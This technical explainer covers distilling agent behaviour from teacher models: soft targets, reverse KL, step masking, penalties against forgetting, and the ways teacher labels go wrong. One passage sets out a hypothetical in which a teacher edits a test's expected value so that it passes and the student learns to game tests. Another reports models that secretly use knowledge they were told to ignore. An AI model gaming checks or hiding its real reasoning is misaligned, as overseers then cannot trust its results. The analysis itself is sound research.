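where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a label of 63 tokens comes with about 9.5 million probabilities. Developers can store just the largest few at each position, but the two models still need the same vocabulary, or some way to translate between them.

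### Sampling when the probabilities are hidden

A closed teacher such as Gemini-3.1-pro returns text, without its full probabilities. The developer can still train towards them, as Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, derive. The KL divergence from teacher to student splits into two averages over the teacher's actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \parallel \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_T}[\log \pi_T(a \mid s)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_T}[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$$

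Training the student doesn't change the first average. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary SFT loss averaged over actions the teacher might write. So if the teacher samples its labels, SFT on those labels minimises the KL divergence on average, without requiring the teacher's probabilities.

The gradients from the example confirm this:

| Sampled label | Chance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
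| Open `invoice.py` | 60% | (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Open `cart.py` | 30% | (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) |
| Search again | 10% | (0.2, 0.7, −0.9) |
| Average | | (−0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The average equals the soft-target gradient. Plain SFT on relabelled windows may therefore already be "soft" in this sense, whatever the developer calls it.

This depends on how the teacher samples. At temperature 0 it always returns its top action, which gives the hard target. A single sample is also a noisy estimate of the teacher's distribution. With one label per situation, three training passes repeat the same sample three times, and a flexible student may memorise it. Labelling many similar situations, or labelling each situation several times, helps average out the noise.

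Gou and colleagues tested sampled labels in a set-up close to relabelling. A model attempted each task several times. A copy of the model then read a record of those attempts and wrote a new decision at each point in it. The student trained on these decisions without seeing the record. On the 749 software tasks the model had practised on, the student's success rate rose from 5.3% to 51.4%, compared with 8.0% for SFT on the attempts themselves. On 494 new tasks, the student's success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%.

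Across six text-adventure games, fine-tuning on labels sampled from the teacher gave an average score of 43.1, and fine-tuning on the teacher's full distribution gave 43.4. Hiding the teacher's probabilities therefore lowered the average only slightly. Results varied more on individual games. On one, the full distribution scored 92.8 and sampled labels scored 84.3, but sampled labels did better on most of the others.

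The number of samples mattered more. Gou and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of having the record in the prompt the student kept without it. On the software tasks, the student kept 31.8% with one set of teacher decisions per attempt and 64.8% with sixteen. Their teacher and student started from the same weights, so the teacher presumably wrote labels much as the student would. Labels from an unrelated teacher may be noisier to learn from.

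### On-policy distillation and reverse KL

On-policy distillation also trains in the student's own situations, but the student writes the text and the teacher only assesses it. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, the documentation for an open-source training library, describes the procedure. The student completes a run. The teacher reads the same text and calculates the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. Each token then gets the signal

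$$\log \pi_T(y_j \mid s, y_{<j}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})$$

If the student opens `cart.py`, the signal is $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, and training makes that action less likely. If it opens `invoice.py`, the signal is $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$. The library also corrects for changes in the student since it generated the text. Prime Intellect requires the teacher to run on vLLM, an open-source model server, because it is the only server that returns probabilities for text the teacher did not generate.

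Averaged over the student's choices, the signal is minus the *reverse* KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_T) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_T(a \mid s)}$$

In the example, the reverse KL is 0.37 and the *forward* KL of soft targets is 0.40. Despite the similar values, the two measures differ sharply on actions that one model takes much more often than the other. Suppose the teacher takes an action 10% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time. That action adds $0.1 \ln 100 = 0.46$ to the forward KL and almost nothing to the reverse KL. If the student takes it 10% of the time and the teacher 0.1%, the contributions swap. Forward KL mainly penalises a student for leaving out things the teacher does, and reverse KL for doing things the teacher wouldn't.

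This gives reverse KL an advantage when the student is too small to copy everything the teacher does. A student that learns one of the teacher's two approaches properly may do better than one that splits its probability between them and does neither well.

The disadvantage appears when the student rarely takes the right action. If the student's probability of opening `invoice.py` drops to 1% and the rest moves to `cart.py`, the forward gradient on `invoice.py` is −0.59, while the reverse gradient is only −0.05. In practice the signal is even less reliable, because the teacher can approve an action only after the student has tried it. Over 20 attempts, there is an 82% chance that the student never opens `invoice.py`, whereas a relabelling teacher writes the missing action into the first attempt.

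Gou and colleagues saw a gap of this kind on two of their text games. Training on sampled teacher decisions kept 97% and 98% of the benefit of the record, while on-policy distillation with similar computation kept 9% and 0.4%. They suggest that a student without the record rarely finds the good decisions, so the teacher has nothing to reinforce. However, the comparison changes both the direction of the KL and who writes the training text, so it can't separate their effects.

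In Li and colleagues' software-repair experiments, on-policy distillation did somewhat better than copying the teacher's runs but worse than DAgger-style labels. Their student models could already search and edit code, so they probably produced many actions that the teacher could rate highly. Relabelling looks most useful where the student never produces the action it needs, and a scorer that finds the student's worst windows should send the teacher many such cases.

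### Soft weights

The second reading keeps one label per situation and varies its weight. The classic version, *reward-weighted regression*, comes from robotics. A program tries actions, scores each one, and trains the student on all of them with weights that grow exponentially with the score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If the actions come from the old student $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the new one can fit them exactly, the result is

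$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

This policy also maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the old student. When $\beta$ is large, the policy is almost the same as the old student, and as $\beta$ shrinks it favours the highest-scoring actions more strongly.

Suppose the scorer gives `invoice.py` 0.65, `cart.py` 0.15 and another search 0.30. With $\beta = 0.25$, the weights are 13.5, 1.8 and 3.3. They change the student's probabilities from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.63, 0.30 and 0.08, which is very close to the teacher's distribution, without using a teacher. This works only because the invented scores are good and the student already opens `invoice.py` in a fifth of its attempts. Weighting can't reinforce an action that never appears in the data.

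With relabelled data, the developer has to be careful about which score sets the weight. The low score that sent step 3 to the teacher belongs to the student's decision to open `cart.py`. The teacher's label is a different action, and the scorer hasn't seen it. Suppose the developer has the scorer judge the labels too:

| Step | Student's action | Teacher's label | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
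| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the weight is the student's score, the label for step 5 counts 3.5 times as much as the label for step 3, although step 3 needed the correction far more. In general, this mistake gives the least weight to the corrections of the worst errors. The teacher's own score is a better choice, but it treats all three labels about equally. The improvement,

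$$w_t = \max\{0,\; r(s_t, \tilde a_t) - r(s_t, a_t)\}$$

gives most of the weight to the steps where the correction should help.

Scoring the labels takes another call per label, and some scorers can't do it. OpenClaw-RL's judge needs to see an action's result, and the teacher's action has none because it was never carried out. A scorer like AgentPRM would work because it uses only the history and the action. Giving more weight to high-scoring labels also brings back some of the pressure to favour actions the scorer overrates. Equal weights are the safer default unless the scorer is clearly good at comparing two actions in the same situation.

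Weights can also vary within a label, which matters because most of its tokens may be reasoning. *CoT-Proxy* gives the teacher's reasoning no weight. Its training examples contain an empty reasoning block followed by the teacher's action, and only the action counts towards the loss. When the student has to fill the block itself at test time, it still reasons in its own way and acts more like the teacher.

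With the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna as teacher, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's score on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, from 7.3% to 35.1%. Also training the student to write the short reasoning summaries that the service returns raised the score to 48.2%. The students trained on complete teacher runs, so the result may not carry over fully to individual labels in the student's own histories. But it suggests that a developer with a closed teacher can still get useful corrections without the hidden reasoning.

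### Masking bad steps

The simplest set of weights contains only 0 and 1. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, used such weights to train on failed runs without correcting them. A critic labels the steps of a run, and the loss leaves out the harmful ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

A harmful step stays in the history. If the agent made a bad edit at step 4 and undid it at step 6, the student learns to undo the edit but not to make it.

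Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion weights, on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed software repair runs from a stronger agent. Claude Sonnet 4 served as the critic, without knowing whether each run had succeeded. It cost $660 for 5,000 runs, or about 13 cents each. JetBrains Research's blog post *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* attributes the low cost to the critic reading the whole run in one call and returning only a list of step numbers with labels.

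These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the student solved:

| Training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successful and failed runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, and failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Even unfiltered failures were very useful, because a strong agent's failed run still contains many competent searches, commands and edits. Adding them to the successful runs hurt performance, but with masking, the combined set scored 1.3 points higher than successful runs alone.

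That gain is small. Each figure averages seven evaluations, but Slinko and colleagues found that two training runs with different random seeds can differ by 1.1 points on average. They repeated the training only for the two sets of failed runs, three times without masking and twice with it. In those repeated runs, masking added 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8), which is the better evidence that it helps.

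The critic was not very accurate. On 444 human-labelled steps, it found 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. About seven in ten harmful steps therefore stayed in the training data. The critic's false positives may explain why also masking steps in successful runs lowered the result to 29.4%. Harmful steps are rarer in those runs, so more of the masked steps were probably fine. But the critic flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those runs, so some of the drop may be noise.

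JetBrains Research suggests having the critic output a confidence score and choosing a cut-off for each dataset. Slinko and colleagues think that weights between 0 and 1 might work even better, but they haven't tried them. *SWE-Lego* (2026) does without a critic. It uses simple text patterns to find error messages in the terminal output and masks the actions that caused them, unless the errors came from running tests or reproducing the bug. This added more than 2 points. It would not have caught the useless edit to `cart.py`, because the environment returned "File saved".

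Masking is a poor substitute for relabelling when the runs come from the student. In Slinko and colleagues' experiments, the steps left after masking came from a better agent, so the student could learn from them. If the invoice run is the student's own, masking steps 3, 4 and 7 leaves actions that the student already takes. Training on them can help prevent forgetting, but it won't teach the student to open `invoice.py`.

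### A gentle update

The third reading uses ordinary hard labels and stops training early. Suppose the label is to open `invoice.py`, and each pass changes the logits by half the gradient. The student's probabilities start at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. After three passes they are 0.58, 0.33 and 0.09, almost the same as the teacher's. After ten passes the student opens `invoice.py` 86% of the time.

The match after three passes is a coincidence, because the student would have stopped at the same place if the teacher's confidence had been 99% or 40%. Small steps limit good corrections as much as they limit the damage from any one label.

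A penalty gives more control. Adding $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the old student $\pi_0$ moves the best solution from certainty to a mixture:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[a = \tilde a] + \lambda\,\pi_0(a \mid s)}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the student's target becomes 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, a soft target built from the student's old probabilities instead of the teacher's. The three readings therefore overlap. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) makes the general point that any token-by-token SFT loss drives the model towards some target distribution. The designer of the loss chooses how much to trust the recorded token and how to distribute the remaining probability.

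Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, make that choice separately for each token. They set a floor $\kappa$ for the probability of the teacher's token, then use the distribution closest to the old student's that meets it. If the old student gives the token a probability of $p$, the target is a mixture with weight

$$\alpha = \frac{\max\{\kappa - p,\, 0\}}{1 - p}$$

on the teacher's token and $1 - \alpha$ on the old student's distribution. Take the three-token command to open `invoice.py`, where the student's probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. With a floor of 0.6, the first and last tokens are already high enough, so their targets stay as they are. The middle token has $\alpha = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and a target of 0.6. Ordinary SFT would push all three towards 1. The method needs no probabilities from the teacher, so it would work with a closed one.

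The floor varies between runs. Jing and colleagues choose how much of the total gap between the student's token probabilities and 1 training should close, then calculate the floor from that share. In this example the gaps are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, so raising the middle token's probability by 0.4 closes 36% of the total.

They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on 8,252 teacher runs covering customer service, coding, search and tool use. These are some of the results, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded:

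| Test | Before | SFT | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, familiar domains | 48.3% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Customer service, new domains | 20.7% | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Function calling | 40.2% | 21.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal tasks | 7.3% | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| Coding problems (BigCodeBench) | 53.5% | 58.2% | 56.5% |

Ordinary SFT nearly halved the model's success at function calling and lowered it on customer-service tasks like those in the training data. SoFT avoided both losses, but SFT did much better than SoFT on terminal tasks, where the model started with little skill. A gentle update may hold a student back when it needs to learn something new, as it often does in the windows sent to a teacher.

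Other methods of limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model worked less well than SoFT. One of them, L2-SP, penalises changes to the model's weights. It lowered the overall score from 30.1 before training to 28.0, while SFT raised it to 31.6 and SoFT to 36.9. Jing and colleagues tuned the strength of SoFT separately for each of the four domains, which may account for part of its lead.

### Forgetting under SFT

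SFT changes a model most where the model disagrees with the target text, and a teacher's text contains many tokens the student would not have written. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT at similar performance on a new task. In its experiments, the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model had forgotten. In one small experiment, SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence, so forgetting seemed to depend more on the divergence than on the training algorithm.

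This relationship is weaker in some later work, so limiting the divergence may not be enough to limit forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, meaning divergence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied the internal circuits of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights as it learned to answer science questions. SFT taught the model the task faster but disrupted more of the circuits behind its earlier abilities.

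*Retaining by Doing* also found that SFT forgets less when its examples come from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the forgetting comes from the training text rather than the loss. Relabelling gets only part of this benefit, because the histories come from the student but the target text comes from the teacher. Parts of the teacher's reasoning may be as far from what the student would write as any text in a complete teacher run.

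*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with standard LoRA training, even though LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. A weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, reduced forgetting substantially, and the model learned the new material slightly better than without the penalty. Combining a penalty of 0.01 with replay of general text almost eliminated forgetting but mildly reduced how well the model learned the new material.

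*CoT-Proxy* tested a similar combination on agents. In each update, 17 teacher runs train the student in the usual way. Three more examples are responses the student wrote before training, to mathematics and chat prompts, and on these a KL penalty holds it to its old probabilities. The penalty therefore doesn't directly resist what the teacher's runs teach. These are the results for the 4-billion-weight student with an open Qwen3.6 model as teacher, where drift is the KL divergence from the original student in thousandths:

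| Training text | Replay | AppWorld | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.3% | 74.7% | 0 |
| Reasoning and actions | No | 28.2% | 68.9% | 42.1 |
| Reasoning and actions | Yes | 29.2% | 74.2% | 2.7 |
| Actions only | No | 14.3% | 71.1% | 12.0 |
| Actions only | Yes | 17.9% | 71.7% | 1.3 |
| Summaries and actions | No | 29.4% | 71.4% | 27.4 |
| Summaries and actions | Yes | 34.5% | 73.3% | 2.2 |

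The student forgot the most when it copied the teacher's full reasoning without replay. Even then, its mathematics score fell by only about 6 points, and its scores on general knowledge and instruction following changed by about a point. Replay recovered nearly all of the loss. It didn't slow learning on AppWorld, though the apparent gains there are within the variation between training runs. The drift test uses the same kind of text as the replay examples, so the fall in drift overstates the benefit of replay.

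These experiments fine-tune a model once, whereas the relabelling loop fine-tunes the student at every iteration. If $\pi_0$ is the student from the previous iteration, the penalty limits each update, but twenty small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change. If $\pi_0$ is the student from before the first iteration, the penalty limits the total change, but it also counteracts every correction the student has learned since then, including the useful ones.

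## When the teacher's correction is wrong

Small steps and penalties limit how far a label moves the student, but the label can still be wrong. In the invoice repair, the teacher could misread what the student has done, or make mistakes when continuing from a mess it would never have made itself. Its label could also depend on information the student doesn't have, or come with an explanation that played no part in the teacher's choice.

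### Misreading the state

At step 6, the student's history may still include its remark that the discount "must" go wrong in the cart. A teacher that accepts this remark may write a neater edit to `cart.py`, even though the fix belongs in another file.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) measured how often teachers overlook earlier, uncorrected mistakes. The teachers were frozen copies of the students, which had 8 or 14 billion weights, and they received written guidance on how to solve each kind of task. A larger model judged samples of the teachers' actions on four agent benchmarks. An earlier mistake remained uncorrected in 83–85% of the student histories, and the teachers' reasoning overlooked it in 19–23% of those cases. In their own histories, the teachers overlooked 10–12% of uncorrected mistakes.

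When the teacher noticed a mistake in a student history, it took a suitable step to fix it about five times in six. When the student history contained a mistake, only about two-thirds of the teacher's actions both recognised it and dealt with it. By the looser standard of whether the action was appropriate for the situation, 80% of the smaller Qwen3 teacher's actions passed, as did 84% of the larger one's. These rates fell to 71% and 76% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning, and to 56% and 60% when it also had to complete a half-written command. A relabelling teacher should therefore write the whole action itself.

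Labels of this quality were still worth training on. Students trained on the teacher's choice of action at points in their own runs had the highest success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On WebShop, for example, the 8-billion-parameter student reached 73.3%, compared with 70.2% when it was trained to copy the teacher's runs. But Gao and colleagues drew their training steps at random from each run. A scorer that picks out the worst windows would send the teacher harder cases, and the teacher's error rate on those could be higher.

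### Situations the teacher wouldn't have created

A teacher can identify the student's mistake and still fail to recover from it. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off student models' mathematical solutions at various points and had a teacher finish them. The teacher was the same model with a reference solution in its input. It reached the right answer less often when it had to continue from a longer portion of a failed attempt. With longer portions of successful attempts, its accuracy stayed level or rose.

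*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how often a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer when it started from a failed attempt. It succeeded in 37% of cases without help, and in only 77% even with the correct solution in its input.

*Knowing When to Teach* (2026) reports a similar decline for reasoning in several languages and suggests a possible cause. As the student's text gets longer, the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's words become closer to the student's. After 20 turns about `cart.py`, the teacher may just continue with `cart.py`.

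According to *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), a teacher's skill at solving problems from scratch is a poor predictor of how well it can finish what a student has started. The paper proposes training the teacher to do this before any distillation. Developers can't train most closed models this way, but they can have several candidate teachers finish a sample of the student's failed runs and choose the one that succeeds most often.

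The evidence from software repair is more encouraging. In experiments by Lauffer and colleagues, 62.3% of runs passed their tests when Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over from a 32-billion-parameter student, compared with 36% of the student's own runs. Later takeovers also made slightly better training data. Students trained on takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the test tasks, respectively. However, these students trained only on runs in which Claude had recovered.

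### Knowledge the student lacks

A label can be right and still teach a bad habit. Suppose that across many codebases, a search for the faulty function lists two files, and the fault is in the second one 60% of the time. A teacher that has seen the reference repair always opens the right file. The student sees only the search results, so it can't learn to do the same. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that the best it can do, under the soft-target loss, is to match the teacher's average over the hidden information:

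$$\pi_\theta(a \mid z) = \sum_r P(r \mid z)\,\pi_T(a \mid z, r)$$

Here $z$ is what the student sees and $r$ is what only the teacher sees. The student learns to open the second file 60% of the time and the first file 40% of the time, so it is right in $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of cases. It would be right in 60% of cases if it always opened the second file. A careful programmer would do even better by first printing a few intermediate totals to see where the error appears. The teacher doesn't need to do that, so its labels never include that step.

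*PAST* (2026) proves with an extreme example that labels from a perfect teacher can teach nothing. A student writes a row of coin flips and succeeds only if they all match, which for eight flips happens once in 128 attempts on average. The teacher has seen the student's finished attempt, and at every position it recommends the value of the student's final flip. A teacher following this rule always succeeds, because it writes the same value eight times. But the student can't see its final flip in advance, so each label looks random to it, and it learns to keep flipping at random. Training on the teacher's own complete runs would have taught the student to repeat its first value. That lesson is lost only when the teacher uses hindsight to label individual steps of the student's attempts.

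Hindsight also changes how the teacher writes. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-weight model solve 100 mathematical problems with and without the solution in its input. Without it, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182.5 times per answer on average. With it, the figure was 8.8. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind:

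| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training on the guided answers more than halved the scores on both AIME tests, although every training answer was correct. Kim and colleagues blame the missing expressions of doubt, which help a model detect that it is on the wrong track. The guided answers were also only about a sixth as long, so the student may have done worse because it learned to stop early. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) supports the first explanation. In its experiments, a teacher with extra information gave lower probabilities to self-correction words, even where they led to the right answer.

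It is safer to withhold the rest of the failed run, the hidden tests and the reference repair from the teacher than to tell it to ignore them, which probably won't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions whose outcomes they could already know, and the models used that knowledge despite instructions to disregard it. Reasoning models did so most, although their written reasoning showed the least sign of it.

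Even then, the teacher may recognise a public codebase from its training data or extract more information from the same input than the student can. This may be why hallucination rose after Gemma-4's warm-up.

### Reasons written after the choice

Suppose the teacher opens `invoice.py` because it has memorized the real fix, but explains this by writing that the failing test is about an invoice. The action is right, and the explanation is true and sounds sensible, but it teaches the student to open whichever file shares a name with the failing test. When a test about the cart fails because of a bug in `tax.py`, the student will open the cart file instead.

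*Recon* (2026), a paper on predicting user actions, distinguishes *reasoning*, which leads from a situation to an action, from *rationalisation*, which works backwards from an action to an explanation. Many explanations fit any one action, so a rationalisation can justify a choice without reflecting how anyone made it. It is hard to say how often relabelling teachers rationalise, because a real reason and an invented one can read the same.

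The risk is greatest when the developer already has the right command and asks a model to add the reasoning. The developer can instead give the teacher only the history, have it write reasoning and a command together several times, and keep a version whose command matches the right one. *Recon* rejects this approach for its own task because users' free-form replies almost never match exactly, but commands such as opening a file are much easier to match. If the teacher opens `invoice.py` in 30% of its attempts, getting a match takes 3.3 attempts on average. If it never opens the file, the history probably doesn't justify that action, and the developer should drop the label.

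### A capable teacher with short-sighted scores

A teacher may be able to finish a task from the student's position and still give poor scores to what the student wrote there. This is a further problem for developers who train on the teacher's probabilities or use them to score steps. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) studies it in on-policy distillation.

They were responding to a common explanation of failures in this kind of training. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes a "prefix trap", in which the histories most relevant to the student are those where the teacher is least reliable. It therefore trains the student on histories from the teacher's runs. Zhao and Yu tested whether the teacher really was lost in the student's histories. They took the points where a 4-billion-weight student and a 9-billion-weight teacher disagreed most,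 from the fifth turn onwards, and had the teacher finish each run eight times:

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's success from these points | 39.9% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| Teacher's success from these points | 44.2% | 10.2% | 27.5% |
| Student's failures that at least one teacher attempt rescued | 45.2% | 14.4% | 51.7% |

The teacher did better than the student everywhere, so it wasn't completely ineffective. But it still failed more often than it succeeded, and on full test tasks it scored 63.1%, 33.5% and 32.0%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the prefix trap also seems to be real. Zhao and Yu call that explanation incomplete rather than false.

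Their own explanation is that the teacher lets the student delay. An agent in these tests has 15 or 30 turns, and looking around once more is reasonable at almost any of them. The teacher therefore gives it a decent probability each time, and the student keeps looking until its turns run out. When they put one of the teacher's successful endings into the teacher's input, the probability it gave to the student's searching and hedging words fell by 6–17%, compared with 4–5% for the rest of the student's reasoning.

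Their repair, Rollout-to-Scorer Distillation (R2S), builds that information into the teacher before the student trains. The teacher finishes up to 2,400 of the student's runs, eight times each. A vote or a judge model picks out the attempts that seem to have succeeded, and the shortest of these, $\tau$, goes into the teacher's input while it scores the rest of the student's run. A copy of the teacher then learns to give the same scores without seeing the ending:

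$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_v \pi_T(v \mid \tau, h)\,\log \pi_\phi(v \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the student's text so far and $v$ runs over possible next tokens. The repaired copy replaces the teacher in otherwise ordinary distillation. These are the results for the 4-billion-weight student:

| Teacher used for distillation | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
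| Fine-tuned on its own selected endings | 76.8% | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| R2S | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

Across four teacher-student pairs, R2S beat the best of three competing methods by 12.8 points on average. The student ran out of turns about half as often as it did with the original teacher. Simple fine-tuning on the endings produced roughly half to two-thirds of the gain in the table, so much of the benefit comes from finding good endings.

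A relabelling teacher writes actions rather than scoring the student's text, so this gap doesn't affect it directly. Its actions can still be short-sighted, because it writes each one without seeing how the run will end. Acting alone, the teacher ran out of turns in 40% of familiar ALFWorld tasks and 57% of WebShop tasks, so its labels would include a lot of unnecessary looking around. A developer could reduce this by having the teacher finish the run several times from that step and using the first action of the shortest successful attempt.

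### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose that at step 6 the teacher treats the test as out of date and changes its expected total. The failing test now passes, and a scorer that receives this result gives the step 0.9. The repair still fails because the checker uses its own copy of the test. Once the student has learned to edit tests, it does so more often in its next rollouts. The scorer rates these edits highly, so the teacher never receives them for correction. If the developer also replays high-scoring steps, the student trains on these edits again.

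A simple model shows how far this can go. Let $b_k$ be the share of these situations in which the student edits the test at iteration $k$, and let it open `invoice.py` in the others. The scorer flags the wrong action with probability $h$ and the right one with probability $f$. The teacher's label is wrong with probability $e$, and the student adopts whatever label it receives. Then

$$b_{k+1} = b_k - b_k\,h\,(1-e) + (1-b_k)\,f\,e$$

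and the share settles at

$$b^* = \frac{f e}{f e + h(1-e)}$$

Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time. With a good scorer, which flags 70% of wrong actions and 15% of right ones, the student ends up wrong in only 5% of cases. If the scorer instead flags 1% of test edits, which are wrong, and 10% of visits to `invoice.py`, which are right, the student ends up wrong in 71% of cases. This scorer keeps sending right actions back to the teacher, which mislabels some of them, and it rarely flags the wrong ones, so most of them stay. The change takes longer than in the first case, and a student that starts out wrong 20% of the time is wrong 42% of the time after 20 iterations.

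When the scorer overrates the teacher's wrong corrections, training on them raises the average step score and lowers the pass rate, so a developer who tracks both can notice the problem. It also helps to have the teacher label randomly chosen steps, because it can then correct actions the scorer overrates. This doesn't help where the teacher makes the same mistake every time.

Even a small share of bad examples can hurt the student's performance. Lauffer and colleagues filtered out repetitive loops, which made up only 3.6% of the examples for their larger student and 8.5% for their smaller one. Leaving the loops in lowered success by 3.6 points for the larger student and 6 points for the smaller one. Each loop contains many nearly identical actions, so loops affect training out of proportion to their share of the runs.

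### Runs that never reset

In the Pokémon loop, each iteration starts where the last one stopped, so the consequences of a wrong label persist in the game as well as in the weights. Suppose a bad habit gives each rollout a 10% chance of leaving the player somewhere it can't escape from. If the game resets every time, about 18 of 20 rollouts stay clear of the trap. Without resets, the first such accident spoils all the later rollouts, and the expected number of good ones is

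$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} 0.9^k \approx 7.9$$

Resets also let the teacher label the same decision again. If the teacher gives a bad label at the first gym, a student that starts again will reach that gym again, and the next label may be better. A student that never resets may pass the gym by luck and keep the bad habit until a similar situation comes up much later. If the student gets stuck instead, it will see the same situation repeatedly, but a teacher that labels it badly once will probably do so every time.

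A weak student that always restarts from the beginning may never reach the later problems, and many real systems can't return to an earlier state. A developer who has saved positions can let the run continue and return to one only when progress stops for several iterations.

### Running the corrected action

The most direct way to check a label is to carry out the action it proposes. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest test of this idea, using a method called CSO. The student was an 8-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching the web and using tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both teacher and scorer, so it could make the same errors in both roles.

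CSO starts with failed runs. At each step, Claude proposes five alternative actions and scores them along with the student's own. A step becomes a candidate if the student's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65. The program then replaces the student's action with each high-scoring alternative, and the *student* continues the run to the end. CSO keeps only alternatives that lead to a correct answer.

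The student trains on pairs of a verified alternative $a^+$ and its own failed action $a^-$ with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better action relative to the worse one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid s)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the student before training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in the experiments, the loss starts at 0.69. If training raises the probability of opening `invoice.py` from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of `cart.py` from 0.7 to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.32.

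On 103 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, the score rose from 35.9% to 49.5%, compared with 44.6% for the best competing method. On 100 questions from XBench-DeepSearch, it rose from 23% to 29%, compared with 25% for the best competing method. These scores are averages over three runs, but the tests are small, and the lead on XBench is four questions.

A comparison on GAIA separates the scorer's contribution from that of the replay:

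| How CSO chose the training pairs | Pairs | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| No training on pairs | 0 | 35.9% |
| Scores only | 4,126 | 43.6% |
| Replay only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Scores, then replay | 671 | 49.5% |

Replay improved the result by about 6 points while discarding five-sixths of the pairs. The scorer added little accuracy, but it cut the number of alternatives that needed testing. Li and colleagues state that CSO supervises only 16% of the steps in a run. That figure may instead be the share of high-scoring pairs that survived the replay, since 671 is 16% of 4,126.

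Many of the discarded alternatives may have been good actions that the student failed to follow up. Some of those that passed were probably lucky. Suppose one alternative in five is helpful and raises the student's chance of success to 65%, while the others leave it at 15%. Among alternatives that pass one replay, the helpful share is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.65}{0.2 \times 0.65 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = 52\%$$

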